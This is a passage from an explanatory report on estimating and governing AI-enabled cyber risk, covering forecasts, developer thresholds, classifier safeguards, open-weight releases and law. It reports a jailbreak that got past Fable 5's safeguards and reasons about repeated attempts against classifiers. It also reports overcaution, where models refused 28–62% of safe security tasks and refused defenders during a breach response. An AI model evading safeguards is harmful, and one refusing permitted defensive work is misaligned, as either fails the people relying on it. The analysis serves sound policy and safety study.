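Halstead and Righetti report that three sets of estimates broadly agree on the overall size of the risk, but the sets are less independent than they look. All the respondents had read a 16-page version of the report that introduced the scenario but left out Halstead and Righetti's estimates. Halstead and Righetti also moved their figures for some of the less certain abilities towards the respondents' answers. They didn't ask respondents how much damage a worm would do, so the calculation uses their own range of $1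 billion to $150 billion for everyone.

Although the totals agree, the estimates behind them also differ on who would be willing to attack. Halstead and Righetti gave a 4% chance that any team of ten would be willing, while the median superforecaster gave 90%.

### The estimates

Using this calculation, Halstead and Righetti found that the imagined level of uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. In each group's results, the upper end of the 90% interval is ten to a hundred times the lower end.

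They also asked respondents about the overall risk directly, in case the calculation left out something important. The first-wave answers for 2026 were:

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with uplift | 41%, or 3.5 times the baseline | 15%, or 3 times the baseline |
| Expected damage from the first such worm, baseline | $2.4 billion (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion) | $990 million ($110 million to $7.8 billion) |
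| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, with uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti derived the second row from their own assumptions about damage and respondents' probabilities. The other rows are respondents' estimates. The baseline for all worms is several times the baseline for the first major one, which is hard to justify. Two worms since 2009 have caused at least $1 billion in damage, which works out at roughly $1 billion a year. Smaller worms could add something, but they shouldn't add this much when a few huge events cause most of the harm. Halstead and Righetti call the higher baselines implausible and give them less weight.

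Part of the gap probably comes from very small probabilities of very large losses. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026. That answer adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected loss, at least as much as the historical average. Few people can intuitively tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, but choosing the lower figure here would reduce the expected loss by between $0.9 billion and $9 billion.

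The proportional increase in risk varied less than the absolute estimates. Whether respondents estimated the chance of a $10 billion worm or the total damage, they put the risk with uplift at about three to five times the risk without it. This supports the view that elite exploits are an important bottleneck, or at least suggests that people who had read the briefing believed they were.

The main calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to have the advantage at first, mainly because users take time to install fixes after software makers issue them. They think the risk would rise for between two weeks and three months, and they are unsure about the longer term.

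### Release policies and an early surprise

In the first wave, Halstead and Righetti also asked how the risk would depend on the way a developer releases such a model. They compared unrestricted open-weight release with two alternatives. In one, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and guards against attempts to get round the refusals. In the other, the public gets this restricted version for four months while selected software companies and security organisations use an unrestricted one. The developer then releases the unrestricted model openly.

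The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both alternatives would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers and worried that more capable groups would steal the model and remove its restrictions. Some doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, who might have many flaws to fix. Others argued an open release at the end would undo much of the benefit. That objection seems too strong if defenders repair the most serious flaws in the meantime, though the model could still help attackers find flaws in software written later.

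Respondents also forecast when AI would reach the imagined level of uplift. The median forecast is 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters in the report's summary, but 2032 and 2030 in its main text. Halstead and Righetti write that these forecasts "now appear conservative", meaning too late. When they ran the survey, leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits for them. In one test on Firefox flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced 181.

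None of the exploits that Anthropic had demonstrated met the full definition of an elite exploit, and specialists with large computing budgets had run the tests. Still, Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would reach the level in their scenario. Models have improved since then, and GPT-6 Astra's working attack on an operating system's hardened core further suggests that the forecast dates are too late. Neither Anthropic's tests nor this attack shows what a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could do in three months.

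### Estimates that change with the evidence

A survey that goes out of date within months is a poor basis for decisions about the next model. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend *Bayesian networks*, which let analysts keep revising an estimate as evidence arrives. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain and arrows run from it to the points it affects. For every point, the analyst states how likely each outcome is, given the points that lead to it. When someone observes one of the outcomes, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities at the other points.

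Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance that criminals are using AI heavily for phishing. She thinks that losses from phishing would rise sharply with a probability of 60% if they are and 20% if they aren't. Losses then do rise sharply. The chance of heavy use goes up to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or 56%. Next, an AI developer reports that it has banned many more accounts for phishing, which she had thought 80% likely with heavy use and 40% likely without it. The chance is now 72%. (All these figures are invented.)

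The network combines two very different kinds of evidence into one estimate, and anyone who disagrees with the estimate can see which number to dispute. Jackson and colleagues want to combine benchmarks, attacks by hired testers and information about real threats in this way. They contrast this approach with developers' capability thresholds, many of which rely only on benchmarks or on a few narrow scenarios. As an example, they break down what researchers know about AI and phishing into measurable variables. They do not propose a single definitive threshold.

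However, the analyst has to supply the network's probabilities herself. For most of cybercrime, that means getting figures like her 60% and 20% from the same sort of experts. She also assumed that the two pieces of evidence were independent once she knew how much criminals used AI. If one alarming news story had led victims to report more losses and the developer to search harder for misuse, she would have treated the story's effects as two separate pieces of evidence. She could correct this by adding a point for news coverage if she thought of it.

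SaferAI's nine models are also Bayesian networks, though simple ones that calculate the loss from benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues note that they can't use their networks to calculate some probabilities, such as how likely an attacker is to succeed at one stage given that he succeeded at another. They would need many more estimates from their experts to do that.

### The dispute over quantification

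Goemans and colleagues, who wrote the safety-case template, think that numerical thresholds suggest more rigour than the field can yet achieve. Halstead and Righetti partly agree. They write that a single number can mislead when experts disagree deeply, and that people may give it too much weight. But they point out that the usual alternative, intuition, is also biased, and its errors are harder to see.

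SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* similarly argues that numerical predictions are easier to check than vague ones. Almost any outcome would fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks. But if an assessor predicts a tenfold increase and the damage hardly changes, they have to look for the mistake.

In the worm study, Halstead and Righetti's figure for whether criminal gangs would be willing to release a destructive worm was 4%, while the superforecasters' was 90%. Without numbers, they could all have called the gangs "possibly willing", and the disagreement would have been hidden. Halstead and Righetti's figure is low partly because they believe gangs avoid attacks that would draw too much police attention, and researchers can look for evidence on that.

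Checking the numbers against later events is much harder than SaferAI suggests. The worm forecasts for 2026 were conditional on either AI no longer improving or a particular study result. AI kept improving, so nobody can score the baseline forecasts. Even an unconditional forecast would take many years of data to check. If the chance of a disaster is 41% a year, a year without one is still more likely than not, so it would hardly count against the forecast.

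Common crimes such as ransomware provide far more cases, but patchy reporting and improving defences make those counts hard to interpret as well. If SaferAI predicted a tenfold rise in damage and damage stayed level, the experts might still have been right about attackers.

SaferAI's researchers cite aviation as a model. The US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a claim with tests of individual parts and records of a very large number of flights. By contrast, Halstead and Righetti could draw on only two comparable worms since 2009 and a handful of experts.

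The objection from Goemans and colleagues is therefore right about thresholds, at least for now. Suppose a regulator prohibited any model that added more than $5 billion a year to the expected damage from worms. Halstead and Righetti's estimate for their imagined level of uplift, $1 billion to $10 billion, spans that limit, so the same evidence could justify either releasing the model or withholding it. The objection is much weaker against using the numbers to decide what to investigate. Halstead and Righetti recommend that developers test their models for the ability to develop elite exploits, which would be sound advice at either end of their range.

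## What do developers and governments decide on this evidence?

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it, to whom and with what restrictions, even if nobody can say how much harm it would do. Most large developers have written down in advance how they will decide. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a *frontier AI framework*, a policy in which the company names the most serious risks, sets the thresholds at which it will add safeguards, and describes those safeguards. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have largely built on these policies instead of setting their own danger thresholds.

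### Where developers draw the line

The Forum describes four ways to set such a point. A company can use the amount of computing that went into training, which is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly. It can use the risk itself, which is what people want to know but is very hard to estimate. It can describe a particular disaster and assess how much the model would help cause it. Or it can set a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the company commits to adding safeguards or restricting release.

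Thresholds for hacking are most often based on capability, because abilities are easier to test than risks and indicate danger better than computing power does. Developers have therefore written policies that fall back on measuring ability instead of uplift. The three best-known policies still differ in what they count. The thresholds below are those in force in January 2026, and the consequences come from the 2025 versions of the policies.

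| Developer and level | What crosses the line | Worded as | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Ability | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | With no human help, the model develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or turns a high-level goal into a novel attack on a hardened target | Ability | Safeguards during development too |
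| Google DeepMind, "Cyber uplift level 1" | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift and harm | A safety case that the company's governance body accepts before general release |
| Anthropic, "Cyber operations" | The model can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Ability, with a trace of uplift | Investigation, and perhaps stronger safeguards |

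Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the question people care about, but it is the hardest to apply because it depends on "additional expected harm". SaferAI and GovAI tried to estimate this, and their results spanned a factor of ten or more. OpenAI's wording doesn't require comparing people with and without the model, so a test can come much closer to showing whether a model meets the threshold. However, a model could meet OpenAI's threshold and still add little to what a group with good tools can already do.

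Even a threshold about ability leaves a lot to judgment. The Forum notes that companies don't agree on what state-of-the-art security is, so they can't easily agree on what "hardened" means. Assessors might disagree about whether the models' success on AISI's unmonitored Zero Energy range counts as an attack on a reasonably hardened target. Meta has tried to be more concrete. One of its thresholds is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in.

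The Forum advises combining several kinds of evidence, since a single test is rarely conclusive. It lists five abilities that deserve particular attention: planning attacks, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. For each one, the developer should ask whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. The Forum admits that nobody yet knows which combination of results should count as crossing a threshold.

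Anthropic's entry is the only one in the table without a fixed consequence. The company's 2025 policy listed cyber operations among the abilities it would investigate, but did not say what level of ability would require which safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. Rathod (2026), a blogger who summarised the model's 245-page documentation, describes this as a judgment call that the policy did not require. Anthropic had little besides judgment to rely on. It later wrote that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model when it published its results, so its researchers had asked the model to find unknown flaws and attack them. Tests have continued to become too easy since then, as Kovacs reported of AISI's hardest range.

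### One model for two groups of users

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable's strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer it to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for it.

The safeguards are mainly *classifiers*, separate programs that examine requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, according to SecurityBrief UK. Ransomware and destructive sabotage are prohibited. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable also blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, which honest professionals do every day. When a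 cyber request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

This arrangement implies that Opus 4.8 is Anthropic's baseline, although the company doesn't present it that way. Anthropic is trying to withhold the abilities its newest model has beyond those of Opus 4.8, so it must regard what Opus 4.8 offers, with that model's own refusals, as acceptable. The agent that solved all of RAND's challenges ran on even older models. Fable's safeguards may do much to keep the newest abilities from criminals, but they can't undo the capabilities novices have gained since 2025.

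The test that Anthropic published with the release measures how well a model rediscovers known flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, so Mythos missed a little over half as many. Some of these flaws may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate both scores. Anthropic also relayed a report from an unnamed security firm that every other leading model the firm tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

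However, Anthropic restricts some other abilities more tightly than finding flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Fable and Mythos 5.1, explains that even the public model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A *system card* is a developer's report on its tests of a model. This one covers four tests of cyber ability: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the company's cyber tests. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

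None of the four tests compares people with and without the model. Anthropic did run exercises with people in biology. For version 5.2, experts worked on two research problems with Mythos, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Their opinion is weaker evidence than a control group would provide, but the cyber tests of version 5.1 include nothing comparable.

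Anthropic argues from the scores that people will try to misuse the model, because it is better at cyber tasks than its predecessors. When the company released Fable 5 in June, it said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that such help is valuable to many adversaries, such as people who could make money from attacks, so they will be motivated to get round the safeguards. For version 5.1, it therefore chose "a wider safety margin", accepting that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests. People whom Anthropic has vetted can use the model's cyber capabilities without those blocks.

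This is the control argument that Goemans and colleagues described. Anthropic assumes that the model can help attackers, which is cautious and means it doesn't have to measure uplift. But the argument includes no specific attacker and no estimate of what that attacker would gain from the model compared with other tools, so an outsider can't tell whether the safety margin is too wide or too narrow.

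Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most system cards in detail, makes a related complaint about the formal thresholds in Anthropic's policy. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he calls the marginal decisions "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by its overall impression. He thinks the decisions are usually good, but for biology he wants Anthropic to say what score would have reached the threshold. The request applies even more strongly to hacking, for which Anthropic's 2025 policy set no definite threshold.

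### Whether the safeguards hold

Once a developer relies on safeguards, its decision depends on tests of them. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had its own staff attack the classifiers and then paid outsiders to try. They spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal *jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse.

Even so, a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards soon prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models were back by 1 July with a new classifier. The technique may not have been universal, so the earlier 1,000-hour search was not necessarily careless, but attackers worldwide can spend far more time than that after a release. The government based its decision on how well the model's safeguards held, without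 any measurement of how much the model had helped anyone.

The new classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". How much protection this gives depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can ban an account long before the hundredth, so monitoring matters as much as the blocking rate. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using models for harmful tasks.

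In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. Both can be true if most of the earlier blocks were mistakes. But blocks would also fall if the classifier had started to let more attackers through, so one would also need to know how many harmful requests each version misses.

### Moonshot's open-weight model

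Moonshot, a Chinese developer, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a classifier on its own servers would not protect copies run elsewhere. The company instead removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

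Removing the material therefore reduced the new model's gain over the old one by about a sixth. For open-weight models, removal has an advantage over refusals, which a user might switch off. But a skilled user may be able to train some of the missing skill back in, and hacking also depends heavily on general programming and problem-solving ability, which no developer wants to remove.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AISI compared the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures than before. Kimi matched Mythos 5, which had been the best closed model in June, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had required users to apply for access to Mythos 5, but within about five months anyone could download a model that did as well on these ranges.

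In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It uses the gap to anticipate when an ability will be available without a developer's protections. Restricting a closed model can give defenders a head start, much like the four months of early access that respondents considered in GovAI's survey of release policies, but it can't keep the ability from attackers for long unless developers of open models withhold it too.

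### The argument from marginal risk

Releasing a model may change little if an equally capable one is already available. This is an argument about *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. Meta relied on this argument in 2024, when it published the weights of Llama 3 405B. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that models learn from information already on the internet, so the starting point for assessing harm should be whether a model makes more harm possible than a quick web search would.

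Wan and colleagues at Meta applied the idea with two baselines. In a small trial with employees, they compared Llama 3 with search engines and judged the uplift "negligible". For phishing, they compared it with other models and found that Llama 3, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and the open-weight model Qwen 2 could all automate moderately persuasive deceptive conversations.

Comparing a model with the available alternatives is the right way to judge a single release. If criminals can already download an equally good tool, withholding another one doesn't stop them, and it may deprive honest users of something useful. The argument's strength depends on how closely the alternatives match the new model for a criminal. GPT-4 Turbo was not quite equivalent to Llama 3, because OpenAI could refuse a request, watch for misuse and close an account. Qwen 2 was a fairer comparison, because anyone could download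 it, as with Llama 3.

OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a version of this argument. The company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Without that promise, two companies could each cite the other's latest release as a reason to relax their requirements.

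The main objection is that the baseline rises with each release, so a series of small steps can add up to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes attackers 10% more effective than the one before, and that developers hold back only a model that adds more than 15%. Every release would pass, but attackers would be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as effective after ten releases as at the start, and nearly seven times as effective after twenty. Mowshowitz was describing this pattern when he wrote that "the frog continues to boil" about the modest improvement in biology between Claude models.

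The same step can also look small or large depending on which model a developer compares against, and so many are available that it can find support for almost any answer. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tests but far ahead of Opus 4.8. Since the company had never released Mythos Preview to the public, a criminal who used Claude would have been moving up from an Opus model. But he might have used a rival's product instead. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI made generally available soon after Mythos Preview appeared, was at least as good at hacking.

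A fixed baseline would prevent the drift. Developers could compare every model with the tools of a certain year, or add up the increases and set a limit on the total. The Forum suggests comparing new models with a reference model to see whether the change is material, which works only if the reference model stays the same for some time. But a fixed baseline could lead a company to withhold a model whose abilities everyone else already offers.

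### Defenders need the same help

Every restriction on attackers also restricts some defenders. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead's team used successive Claude models to find flaws in the Firefox browser, and he said each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Mythos 5.2 still found flaws at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1. This ability can look alarming in a system card, but it makes Firefox safer if Mozilla fixes a flaw before an attacker finds it.

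In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face's staff asked leading models to help with the response, but the models refused critical parts of the work, so the staff used open-weight models that the company ran itself. Saebo and colleagues cite the incident as a reason for building CyberDualEval, a benchmark that tests whether models help with safe security work and refuse risky work.

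The benchmark has 430 tasks based on known flaws, each with three parts. The model first has to find and explain the flaw, which the researchers always count as safe. It then writes a *proof of concept*, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. Finally, it writes a working exploit, which the researchers always count as risky. Proofs of concept can be safe or risky, since some merely crash a program while others are nearly an attack. Three security experts therefore rated each one from 1 to 4 by how little work would remain for an attacker, and the researchers treated ratings of 1 and 2 as safe.

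To check that these ratings were meaningful, the team asked two AI models to turn proofs of concept into exploits. The models tried each task with and without the finished proof of concept.

| Rating of the proof of concept | DeepSeek, without → with | MiMo, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 → 17 of 24 | 11 → 18 of 24 |
| 4 | 15 → 26 of 27 | 21 → 26 of 27 |

Neither model succeeded on any of the tasks rated 1. This is a small uplift experiment in which the attacker is a machine, which avoids the difficulty of recruiting criminals. It can't show how much a person would gain from the same answer, but it supports the idea that some proofs of concept can be far more dangerous to hand over than others.

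Saebo and colleagues then tested ten models. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two complied with some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. In the part of the benchmark that could be checked automatically, they completed 62% to 68% of the safe tasks and 59% to 64% of the risky ones.

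In this test, the cautious models hindered defenders considerably, while an attacker could pick an open-weight model instead. The result is a strong argument against judging safeguards by refusals alone, but weaker evidence that the cautious developers should relax them. Some tasks come from a public archive of exploits, so refusing them withholds little that an attacker couldn't look up. A refusal by a much stronger model to help with an unpublished flaw could matter a great deal.

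Perhaps no classifier could draw a line between safe and unsafe that everyone would accept. When two of the experts rated the same proof of concept, they gave it the same score only 52.5% of the time, and in about one case in six they disagreed on whether it was safe. Vetted access avoids some of these hard cases because it depends on who the user is. But a hospital's small IT team may never apply, and an organisation under attack has no time to. Anthropic partly addresses this with Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan code for flaws and is open to Anthropic's enterprise customers without vetting for the cyber programme.

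### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they assess whether a model has reached them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the assessment and say how much outsiders were involved in it. The law lets developers choose the thresholds and tests.

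Its definition of catastrophic risk fits poorly with the attacks of 2025 and 2026. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If a gang robbed a thousand small companies using an agent it supervised closely, those attacks would not count. Most developers' own policies are broader, since they also cover help that models give to people with little expertise.

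SB 53 does contain a marginal comparison. Developers may disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for large general-purpose models such as LLMs. A developer can't disregard the risk just because a rival's chatbot gives the same information, so this part of the baseline doesn't rise with every model release.

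New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and requires the same kind of published framework. However, it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

The EU AI Act sets stricter testing requirements. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with very large amounts of computing, must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess four risks, including cyber offence, which the code describes as covering both lower barriers for attackers and greater impact from their operations.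 Signatories must also estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, but may express these estimates in words instead of numbers.

The code lists human uplift studies as one of several suitable methods, alongside question sets, benchmarks and simulations. Neither American law requires uplift studies. A developer could therefore comply with all three laws by testing the model's ability and giving a reasoned account of the risk, without comparing what people achieve with and without the model.
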